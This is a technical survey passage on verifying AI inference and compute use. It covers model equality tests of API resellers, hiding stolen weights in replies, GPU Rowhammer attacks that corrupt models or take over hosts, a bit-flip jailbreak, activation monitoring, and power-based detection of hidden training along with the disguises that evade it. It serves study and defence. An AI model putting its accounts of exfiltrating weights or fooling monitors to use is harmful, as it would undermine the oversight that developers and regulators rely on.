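Most of these methods need the provider to save activations, share seeds or run special software. The main exception is statistical tests of ordinary replies. Zhou and colleagues surveyed cryptographic and hardware protections against providers and found that customers could not adopt any of them on their own.

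Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the question as a comparison of two samples. The verifier collects replies from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts, and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. It measures the similarity k of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. If y and y′ are replies from the trusted copy, and z and z′ are replies from the provider, the test estimates

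$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2E[k(y,z)].$$

This is zero if the distributions are the same. Suppose the trusted copy answers a question "A" half the time and "B" half the time, while the provider answers "A" 90% of the time and "B" 10%. If k is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, the result is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. The researchers released a million replies from five models, including compressed and watermarked versions, for testing such methods.

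The trusted sample can also come from a closed model's official service, so the verifier doesn't always need the weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, using eight model configurations and four sets of test questions. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test compares only the sampled replies. Even a faithful service would fail about one test in 20 at the 5% significance level used.

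Occasional substitution is especially hard to detect this way. If a provider substitutes another model for a random share ρ of requests, MMD² is ρ² times its value for full substitution, or 1/400 of that value at ρ = 5%.

Token-DiFR also works without the provider's help if the customer sets the temperature to zero, because the model should then always choose its top-scoring token. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this to check five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were close to those of the original 16-bit model. SiliconFlow's resembled those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could defeat such a check by running the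 right model only when a customer asks for zero temperature.

### Limiting the theft of weights through replies

Developers can use the same comparison to protect their weights. An intruder who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies, for instance by writing "daily" to send a 0 and "each day" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer would collect the replies and decode them.

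Rinberg and colleagues assume that the intruder fully controls the server and that the accomplice can send any prompt. All replies leave through a separate gateway, which logs them correctly. A second, trusted server reruns a random selection, and the intruder cannot predict that selection or influence the random numbers used for sampling. The scheme does not cover other routes, such as stealing a disk or signalling through the timing of replies.

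To avoid detection, the intruder can use only tokens that the verifier would accept. If Aₜ is the set of acceptable tokens at position t, the whole reply can carry at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t| \text{ bits},$$

whatever code the intruder uses. A free choice among 65,536 tokens would carry 16 bits. With a known seed, usually only one token is acceptable, and it carries nothing. If rounding leaves two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions, the average is 0.02 bits per token, or about one eight-hundredth of the free choice.

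In tests with the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score. The researchers therefore sorted low-scoring tokens into two groups. A token among the model's top few candidates counts as "suspicious", and if the cutoff is the top eight, it can carry at most three bits of information. Any other low-scoring token counts as "dangerous".

The paper measures the bound using replies to 500 ordinary chat prompts from four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the Qwen model, an undetected intruder could use less than 0.5% of the replies' capacity, so a theft would take over 200 times as long. The paper estimates that smuggling out a 1 TB model through 1 TB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. It reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

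The verifier can check a random sample of replies instead of every one. If 1% of replies contain hidden data that the test would flag, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100.

The bound applies only to intruders who want to stay hidden. An intruder who controlled 10,000 servers could send a small part of the weights from each and finish before anybody responded, unless the gateway held back replies until they passed the check. Intruders might also find prompts for which the model often has several almost equally good next tokens. This would let each reply carry more of the weights, though Rinberg and colleagues have not measured how much more.

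## Memory faults that alter a running model

A hash check at load time shows that the server read the right weights file. The weights stay in the GPU's memory for as long as the server runs, and the attestation report doesn't change if a bit in that memory later flips. Radiation and failing hardware sometimes flip bits. In a Rowhammer attack, an attacker flips them deliberately, using an ordinary program that has no permission to write to the model's memory.

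### How Rowhammer flips a bit

GPU memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row of cells, about every 23 milliseconds on NVIDIA's RTX A6000 workstation card. Reading from a row activates it, which slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program activates one row often enough between refreshes, the bit in a weak cell nearby can flip between 0 and 1. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, found that this took at least 12,300 activations on the A6000.

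The attacker needs to run code on the same GPU as the victim and have data in a memory row next to some of the victim's data. This can happen when a cloud provider lets several customers take turns on one GPU.

The damage depends on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point number (FP16) has one sign bit s, five bits for an exponent e and ten bits for a fraction m, and normally has the value

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right).$$

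For a weight of 0.5, s and m are 0 and e is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight changes from

$$2^{14-15} = 0.5 \quad \text{to} \quad 2^{30-15} = 32{,}768.$$

In half precision (fp16), flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to 32,768, while flipping the lowest fraction bit only changes it to about 0.5005. A layer adds up the products of many weights and inputs, so one weight that is 65,536 times too large can outweigh the rest. Most weights in a typical model are vulnerable to this flip because any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in the top exponent bit. In bf16, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

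### GPUHammer and GPUBreach

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, at the University of Toronto, attacked four banks (blocks of rows) of an A6000's memory for about 30 hours each and found eight bit flips. The card was running with its error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra bits that let memory detect and repair small errors.

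They then used four of these flips against five image-recognition models with FP16 weights. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit and reduced accuracy from 57–80% to about 0.1%. The other two hit the fraction and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each with a different weight in the vulnerable cell. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy a model's accuracy. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

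*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attacks the GPU's page tables, much as DDRop attacks those of Intel's TDX. By flipping a bit in its own page table, the attacking program could read and write all of the GPU's memory. It could then change any weight directly, not just those stored in weak memory cells. The researchers also copied a language model's weights out of memory.

They sabotaged image models without altering the weights, by changing a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, while it was in GPU memory. The accuracy of five models again fell to about 0.1%, and running time changed by less than 7%. The attack then took control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. ECC was off, as it was by default at two cloud providers the team checked. NVIDIA replied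 that it might update its security notice.

Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also gained control of the host through the GPU's page tables, but only when the IOMMU was off. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* lists the RTX 3060, a consumer card, among the vulnerable models.

### GPUThor and error correction

The early attacks produced few bit flips. On the A6000, GPUHammer found 16 per gigabyte, GPUBreach 45 and GDDRHammer 758. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raised the count to more than 114,000 per gigabyte by activating the rows next to the target 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. With ECC off, the time needed to gain control of the host through an A6000 fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

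ECC on these cards appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one flipped bit per block and detect two. Three flips can produce the same error pattern as a single flip elsewhere, so the hardware flips a fourth bit that was correct and reports a successful repair. The table shows what the researchers found in four banks of each card.

| Card | Flips per GB, ECC off | Blocks with two flips, ECC off | Blocks with three flips, ECC off | Errors with ECC on |
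|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | 94 detected but uncorrectable, 1 silent |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | Not tested |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | Not tested |
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | Not tested |

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack takes over the host on all four cards with ECC on. The paper demonstrates this only for the A6000, because the team rented the other three cards from a provider that did not let it turn on ECC. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack, since it had far more double flips.

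With ECC on, the A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error per hour of hammering. Each one kills every job on the card and requires a reset. But the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop after detecting the error, and programs can use the corrupted data in the meantime. That delay was long enough for the researchers to take control of a host with its IOMMU off. The silent error didn't stop the GPU, and they used it to take control with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable flips took four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. They did not measure the effect on model accuracy.

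The researchers informed NVIDIA in April 2026, and the company published a notice on 21 August. The notice recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring error reports and restricting untrusted programs. The Next Web says there is no patch and that a complete fix needs new hardware. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, says the attack has no number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and that Rowhammer affects memory from many makers.

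### Data-centre GPUs

None of these studies flipped a bit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the H100, the B200 and most other GPUs for large models use. GPUHammer caused no flips on an A100, and GPUThor caused none on an A30. GPUThor also caused none on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards without HBM. However, GPUThor tested only 1 GB of memory on each of these cards, and neither team tested an H100 or a Blackwell GPU.

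HBM can still be vulnerable. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which about 20,000 activations were enough to flip bits in HBM2, an older generation. The GPUs that showed no flips may have protections that the attack patterns didn't evade, or error correction inside the memory chips may have hidden single flips. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA has said in a notice that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

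The Next Web repeats a report that the attack could still work on the A100. The GPUThor paper argues that three bit flips in one block would defeat the A100's error correction too, but an attacker would first have to cause them, and nobody in these studies caused any flips on the A100.

NVIDIA's confidential mode offers some protection. It assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine, so another customer's program cannot share a memory bank with the model. The mode doesn't separate programs inside the virtual machine, so a malicious software package or code written by an AI agent might still attack from there. Lin and colleagues list GPUBreach's effect in confidential mode as unknown.

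### How few flips a language model can withstand

A language model with a billion 16-bit weights contains 16 billion bits, yet *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which fewer than ten bit flips wrecked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In the paper's own tests, reversing the signs of 100 large weights reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 67.3% to 21.5%, and that of the smaller Qwen3-0.6B from 67.8% to 14.8%. Choosing the weights required no training data or optimisation.

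Flips can also change a model's behavior without disabling it. In *PrisonBreak* (2025), which the GPUThor paper cites, Coalson, Woo and colleagues used at most 25 targeted flips to jailbreak language models, that is, to get around their refusals. This may be more dangerous than a collapse in accuracy, because the model could still answer most questions normally and its operator would have little reason to investigate.

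Results like these depend on choosing the right bits, and a real attacker can't choose them as freely as a simulated one. About one bit in 75,000 can flip at GPUThor's rate for the A6000, compared with about one in 540 million at GPUHammer's rate. The attacker has to get a sensitive weight onto a weak cell, and usually needs a copy of the weights to know which ones are sensitive. Keeping the weights secret therefore offers some protection, but an attacker who controls the page tables can read the weights and then change any of them.

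### What the usual defences miss

ECC is still worth turning on. It stops the earlier attacks, and it lengthened GPUThor's preparation on the A6000 from about a minute to four days. It uses about 6% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%, so some operators leave it off. A sudden rise in corrected errors can also warn the operator of an attack. But the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and it includes cases where ECC repaired three flipped bits wrongly. Stronger codes can handle more flips but need more memory and bandwidth.

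The memory chips have their own defence, which tracks frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. On the A6000 it can track 16 rows per bank. Attackers defeat it by also activating decoy rows, so that it stops tracking the rows they are hammering. Lin and colleagues found that it appears to act only about once every 72 refresh commands, which gave GPUThor more time to hammer. A newer method counts every row's activations, so decoys shouldn't defeat it, but it has to be built into the memory.

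An operator could rehash the weights at regular intervals, but if the check runs every ten minutes, a corrupted model can answer users for up to ten minutes before anyone knows. An attacker with full control of the memory could also restore the original weights just before each check. Hashing the weights would not have detected GPUBreach's change to cuBLAS, which left the weights intact, so the operator would also have to check the program code in GPU memory. The GPUBreach paper recommends cryptographic integrity checks on the page tables, which it says would stop the attack completely.

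Running every computation twice and comparing the results doubles the work. It catches a fault that affects only one run, but both runs will produce the same wrong answer if they read the same corrupted weights. The second run therefore needs its own copy of the weights in separate memory, preferably on another machine. The recomputation tests described earlier meet this condition, but they check only a sample of replies, so a model that misbehaves on a few rare prompts could easily pass.

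### BARE-AI

BARE-AI, published in October 2026 by researchers at three US universities, monitors the model's activations as it runs. It relies on each layer's activations following a fairly stable pattern, which a corrupted weight disturbs. Counters in the accelerator would record statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the variance, the share of values near zero, and how far the activations have drifted from a stored profile of the uncorrupted model.

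A detector called PULSE then decides whether the model has been altered. Rahaman and colleagues trained it on runs of healthy and attacked models, using three kinds of classifier that vote on the result. It adjusts its alarm threshold to each model:

$$\tau = \mu_c + 2\sigma_c,$$

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of a signature computed from healthy runs. If these signatures followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of healthy runs would exceed the threshold.

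After an alarm, BARE-AI looks for the damaged layers by averaging how far each of a layer's k statistics has moved from its healthy value:

$$\text{ASI} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|\frac{v_j - v_j^{\text{clean}}}{v_j^{\text{clean}} + \delta}\right|.$$

Here δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a layer has only two statistics. If the share of near-zero values falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and the other statistic stays the same, the index is (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. The system subtracts the layer's normal index and flags the layer if the result is more than two standard deviations above average.

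To repair a flagged layer, BARE-AI computes how many standard deviations each weight is from the layer's healthy mean, and resets a weight to that mean if it is too far away. In a layer with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, the weight that jumped from 0.5 to 32,768 would be 163,840 standard deviations from the mean, so the repair would set it to 0. This removes the damage but doesn't restore the original 0.5, because BARE-AI keeps no copy of the weights.

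The researchers tested six image models and three language models against random flips, flips chosen for maximum damage, and adaptive attacks designed to keep the statistics normal. The table gives some of the main results.

| Model | Flips | Healthy accuracy | After attack | After repair | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 15 | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 97.8% |
| ViT-B (images) | 20 | 85.0% | 25.0% | 81.0% | 93.0% |
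| BERT-Large (language) | 200 | 91.0% | 1.25% | 9% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (language) | 100 | 67.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (language) | 100 | 67.8% | 15.0% | 28.0% | 84.0% |

Detection worked best for exponent flips, at 95–98%, and worst for fraction flips, at 70–75%, but fraction flips usually do little harm. Against adaptive attacks on image models, detection accuracy was at least 93.8%.

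False alarms are a bigger practical problem. They occurred in 2.9–4.2% of cases when the team made one to eight random flips in image models, and in 10–15% in the tests of fraction flips. If a 3% rate applied to each request, a server would raise 30,000 false alarms per million requests to a healthy model. The operator would not want each one to trigger a repair, because a repair could reset undamaged weights.

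The repair results for image models are also uncertain. For the attack that reverses the signs of large weights, one table shows ViT-B recovering from 24.9% to only 41.8%. Another table gives the same accuracy after an attack but shows recovery to 93.8%, which is higher than the unattacked model's 81.2%. The lower figure is more plausible because, in a layer whose mean is near zero, reversing a weight's sign hardly changes its distance from the mean, so the repair rule can't distinguish the altered weight from the original.

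Nobody has built BARE-AI in silicon. The team imitated the counters in software on an A6000 to measure detection. It estimated the hardware overhead separately, by synthesising a circuit design for a 28-nanometre process and comparing it with a scaled version of Eyeriss, a small research accelerator. For four image models, the monitor added less than 3% to energy use, less than 4% to chip area and 9–12% to inference time. With only 20 counters, the added inference time fell to about 6% and detection accuracy was 93.6%.

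These overheads are for a simplified detector, a neural network with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons. The detection rates come from the larger set of classifiers, so the paper doesn't show that one design achieves both. Rahaman and colleagues point out that ECC needs more redundancy to correct more flips, while their monitor's overhead stays constant. But ECC restores the exact data when the number of flips is within its limit, and BARE-AI does not.

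The monitor should be hard to attack with Rowhammer, because its few kilobytes of data would sit in a different type of memory on the accelerator chip. But it depends on trusted firmware, and an attacker who compromised that firmware could change the monitor's settings. BARE-AI is therefore better suited to protecting an honest operator from other people's programs than to protecting a verifier from the operator. The paper also reports no tests of jailbreaks or backdoors made by flipping bits, which might disturb the statistics much less than an attack that ruins the model.

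## Detecting abnormal workloads from counters and power draw

BARE-AI looks for damage to a model by monitoring its activations. Coarser readings, such as a chip's power draw, temperature and clock speed, can help a verifier tell what kind of work the chip is doing, though they are unlikely to reveal a single flipped bit. A regulator might use these readings to check whether a data centre that claims only to answer users is also training a new model, and a cloud provider might use them to detect cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs.

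### Why training looks different

Transistors use energy when they switch. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard formula for a chip's power,

$$P = \alpha C V^2 f + P_{\text{static}},$$

where V is the supply voltage, f the clock frequency, C the capacitance of the circuits and α the share of that capacitance that switches in each clock cycle. The chip draws the static part even when nothing switches. A program affects how much of the chip switches and when, so it leaves a pattern in the power draw and, more slowly, in the temperature.

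A model runs only a forward pass when it answers a user. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The weight update that follows mostly moves data to and from memory, so the GPU briefly draws less power. In a large training run, many GPUs compute at the same time and then exchange their results, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

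A single reading is rarely enough to identify training, because some other workloads are just as demanding. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 286 deliberately difficult configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range typical of training.

Detectors therefore also use changes over time. They cut a recording into windows and reduce each window to numbers called features. One such feature is the standard deviation of power draw. A GPU that alternates between 300 and 600 watts has the same average power as one that draws a steady 450 watts, but the standard deviations are 150 and 0 watts. A classifier then turns the features into a score. A common choice is a random forest, which consists of hundreds of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no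 tests to the features. The score is roughly the share of trees that classify the window as training, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more training but causes more false alarms.

### Nine readings from the chip

Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings once a second through NVML, NVIDIA's standard library for monitoring its GPUs. They recorded how busy the processor and memory were, the memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Taking these readings does not measurably slow the GPU. An alternative method based on NVIDIA's profiling tool adds 1,200–5,300% to a program's running time.

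The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle GPUs. The classifier used 166 features from each 30-second window and sorted windows from new runs into training and other work with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

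The training data included other runs of the same workloads, which made the test easier. When Rahman and Tajdari held out each undisguised workload completely, a classifier trained only on undisguised work averaged 97.6% accuracy. They also tested each GPU model with a classifier trained on the other eight, and accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4%. A verifier could therefore probably use one classifier for several generations of NVIDIA chips if the training data is varied, but classifiers trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs. No test used more than eight GPUs or more than one server, whereas frontier training runs use thousands of GPUs.

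### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski coil, which senses the magnetic field around a cable, to the power supply of one H200 GPU. The coil recorded the current about 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads and 17 open-weight language models, each model during inference and three kinds of training.

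The detector used 30 features, mostly measures of how the signal's strength was spread across frequencies. On language models absent from its training data, it separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55%. Almost all of the signal from AI work was below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still 94.6% at about 38,000 samples a second, so an instrument with a much lower sampling rate may be good enough. However, the inference recordings only covered models processing existing text. A real service also generates replies token by token, which uses the GPU differently.

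Both of these detectors need examples of training workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded the work an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. The declared work was processing prompts, generating tokens and idling, with a small 168-million-parameter model on one H200. Kimpson used an isolation forest, which splits the data at random until each time window is separated from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate, so they get higher scores. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

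It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the GPU was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. There were no false alarms during those 29 minutes, but such a short test can't rule out a rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for a single GPU. Undeclared non-AI programs also set off alarms almost continuously, because an alarm means only that the work doesn't match the declaration.

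This method depends on an honest and complete reference recording. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the reference windows exceeded it. If training makes up about 5% of those windows, the threshold rises to the level of training. In one test, adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of declared work reduced detection of one hidden run to zero, with no visible sign of a fault in the monitor. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with known training. That training must closely resemble the declared work, because the contaminated monitor still caught more than 99% of ordinary training and would appear to work if tested with it.

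### Meters for a whole facility

A probe on every GPU would be expensive in a large data centre. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated power data to study whether one meter on the facility's supply could detect the periodic power draw of a large training run.

The rhythm drifts as GPUs slow down or heat up, so a search for one fixed frequency soon fails. Their detector uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It divides five minutes of data into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how much each frequency stands out in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames that stands out most overall, with a penalty for large jumps between frequencies. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training. It needed only two meter readings a second, each averaged over no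 more than half a second.

A slower meter or a monthly electricity bill would miss this rhythm. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100-class chips draws about 10 megawatts and argues that a load of this size does not show that the facility is AI-specific. Monitoring through the power company also requires the company's cooperation, and an operator could avoid such monitoring by generating its own electricity.

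Measuring how much computation took place is harder than recognising training. In their study of covert compute, Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that an A100 used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the number format. The range was still 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules when they assumed that the verifier had confirmed the declared format. The verifier has to accept any total energy that honest work could have used, so the meter cannot rule out hidden work of up to

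$$C_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C_{\text{declared}} + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}}.$$

Here C is a number of operations, r is the energy per operation, and ΔE₀ is the uncertainty about energy not spent on computation. The worst case occurs when the declared work takes up 42% of the machine's capacity. As a fraction of that capacity, the hidden work could then be as much as

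$$\frac{2.19 - 1.10}{0.51} \times 0.42 + 0.26 \approx 1.16.$$

The result can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. This upper limit is cautious, but in an experiment Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of a machine's capacity without exceeding the energy limit. The upper limit falls to 0.059 if the verifier can also rerun the declared work at a known clock speed and makes several further assumptions. No deployable method yet lets a verifier confirm the clock speed.

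Rahman and Tajdari speculate that energy-based features may become more important as detectors improve, because training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. The A100 measurements are a reason for caution, because the extra arithmetic is unavoidable but the energy it takes can vary. Power measurements are therefore better evidence of what kind of work a chip is doing than of how much.

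### How much disguises help

All these teams also tested detection against operators who disguise a training run as something else. Their results are not directly comparable because the disguises, hardware and definitions of a detection differ. For the chip-level studies, the table gives results for disguises absent from the detector's training data.

| Study | Most disguises | Hardest disguise |
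|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip telemetry | 95.2% on average, or 92.2% including attackers who know the detector | 42.6% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, current probe | At least 99% for three of four | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson, comparison with declared work | At least 99.9% of windows | At least 99.9% of windows |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated facility | At least 95% of five-minute windows in most settings | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs over a day |

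Rahman and Tajdari went furthest in testing adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the detector. They improved the disguises and the detector in turn over five rounds. In the last round, the attackers could study the existing detector in detail, and its detection rate fell as low as 6%. After retraining on those attacks, the detector caught all of them. But a verifier would first need examples of a new disguise, and an operator would have no reason to share them. Kimpson's near-perfect result is weaker evidence that detection can withstand such attacks, because none of the disguises in that study were adapted to the detector.

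Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule looks for the short drop in power during a weight update. They tuned it to cause no additional false alarms in their own recordings, so that result is weak evidence of how often it would cause them elsewhere. Kimpson later applied two of their detectors to new recordings from an H200. The one trained on disguised examples flagged every window of ordinary prompt processing as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of these windows but completely missed one form of hidden training. The comparison is imperfect because Kimpson used different equipment and features, but it suggests that verifiers should recalibrate a detector for each place they use it.

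Disguises also make training less efficient. In Gargiulo and Kulp's examples, they reduced training speed by 28–69%. In small training experiments, the most effective disguises against the facility meter required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result. Even an imperfect monitor could therefore be useful if evading it made secret training take much more time or computation.

### When training is rare

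A detector with 98.2% accuracy can still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose a regulator applies Rahman and Tajdari's detector to 10,000 observation windows, of which 1% contain training. With their rates of 98.9% and 3.06%, the expected numbers of true and false alarms are

$$100 \times 0.989 \approx 99 \quad \text{and} \quad 9{,}900 \times 0.0306 \approx 303.$$

If 1% of windows contained training, only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. In the study, 97.4% were correct because more than 60% of the runs were training, but a real data centre could have far less training. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs produces 28.8 million half-minute windows a day, so at the study's false-positive rate, an operator doing no training would set off about 880,000 alarms daily. For 90% of alarms to be correct when 1% of windows contain training, the false-positive rate would have to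 fall to about 0.11%.

Combining windows before raising an alarm can reduce false positives, but errors tend to cluster. An unusual inference job that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next, so a long recording can repeat the same mistake. A rule that required three flagged windows out of five would reduce the false-positive rate from 3.06% to about 0.03% only if errors were independent.

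In their facility study, Kimpson and colleagues combine five-minute windows over a whole day. They first compute a p-value for each window, which is roughly the share of simulated windows without a large training run that score at least as high. They convert the p-value into

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

and multiply these numbers together as the day goes on. A window with p = 0.25 gives e = 1 and changes nothing, while one with p = 0.0004 gives 25. The verifier raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. If the data centre isn't doing a large training run, the chance of this ever happening is designed to be at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, there were three false alarms. Among the best-disguised runs, this method caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day.

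The guarantee assumes that the simulated windows represent all innocent work. Some non-AI programs have a similar rhythm, and if an honest operator ran one, the evidence against them would keep growing. An alarm should therefore lead to questions or an inspection, not straight to a penalty. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate before deciding whether anyone broke the rules.

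### A monitoring chip stacked on the processor

Cars, cameras and drones increasingly run AI models on their own chips, which is called edge AI. These devices often have little spare power for security software, and strangers may have physical access to them. Kurshan, Xie and Franzon (2025), in *3D Guard-Layer*, propose attaching a second chip directly above or below the main one. Short vertical connections would let the second chip read activity counters and sensors for heat, power and electrical noise in individual parts of the processor. It could also run backup models and take over if it detected an attack. Kurshan and colleagues estimate that the second chip would add 3.75% to the manufacturing cost of more expensive systems and close to 60% to that of the cheapest, but they did not build it or test whether it could detect attacks.

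Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) developed the monitoring part of this idea in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*. They ran six simulated workloads on an L40S, a data-centre GPU, and took 20 readings ten times a second. Three of the workloads were normal: an idle GPU, repeated matrix multiplication to represent training, and a small network to represent inference. The other three imitated cryptocurrency mining, the theft of data from GPU memory, and Rowhammer.

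Training and the Rowhammer program both kept the GPU fully busy, but training drew an average of 349 watts and Rowhammer 237. The mining program averaged 87 watts while reported GPU activity was zero, which Benda and colleagues treat as a sign of mining. They conclude that power, temperature, clock speed and PCIe traffic together can separate all six workloads. They do not report an accuracy or false-alarm rate, and six programs on one type of GPU could easily differ by chance in ways that real software would not.

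The outgoing traffic reported for the data-theft program is also hard to believe. The program was meant to copy a gigabyte from the GPU repeatedly, but the reported traffic averaged 603 kilobytes a second. At that speed, a single copy would take about 28 minutes, and the recording lasted five minutes. The inference program showed slightly more traffic, although it had no stolen data to send. Either the counter missed most of the traffic or the data-theft program was not working as intended.

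Benda and colleagues collected the readings through NVML with the permissions of an ordinary user, so an attacker who controlled the operating system could have falsified them. The proposed hardware is a separate chip with its own sensors, whose readings should be much harder to falsify, but the experiment did not test it. The results show only that some crude differences between workloads are visible in readings that existing software can collect.

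### Readings the operator can falsify

A regulator who relies on NVML has the same problem. The software that collects the readings runs on the operator's machine, and a dishonest operator could replace it with a program that invents readings or replays old ones. A better classifier cannot fix this, because the substituted readings may be real recordings of permitted work.

Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and list three protections their results depend on. The monitor must read the counters by a route the operator cannot alter. The hardware must sign the readings and include a fresh nonce, so that nobody can substitute or replay them. The monitoring software must start through secure boot and attest to its own code. Kimpson and colleagues say in their covert-compute paper that suitable tamper-resistant reading routes and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist. Even if manufacturers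 built them, the signatures would still depend on keys inside the operator's chips, and researchers have extracted such keys from several processors.

The verifier can instead use its own probe. An operator cannot change the probe's readings through software without changing what the GPU does. But the verifier needs physical access, protection against tampering with the probe and its connection, and probably continuous on-site supervision. The probe also measures only current. Kimpson's probe missed the power that the GPU draws through its PCIe slot, and neither Kimpson nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested one probe on several GPUs at once.

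Attested readings would suit a large cloud provider that monitors its tenants, because the provider controls the hardware and needs to cover many chips cheaply. A regulator who distrusts the provider has more reason to pay for separate probes. The regulator could also use a few probes to check a larger set of signed readings. In a small test of this kind, Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop computer's power at the wall socket with the GPU's own readings. For undisguised work, the two rose and fell by almost the same amount, with a typical error of 38 watts. The socket measurements also showed extra work by the main processor, which some disguises caused and the GPU's readings did not show.

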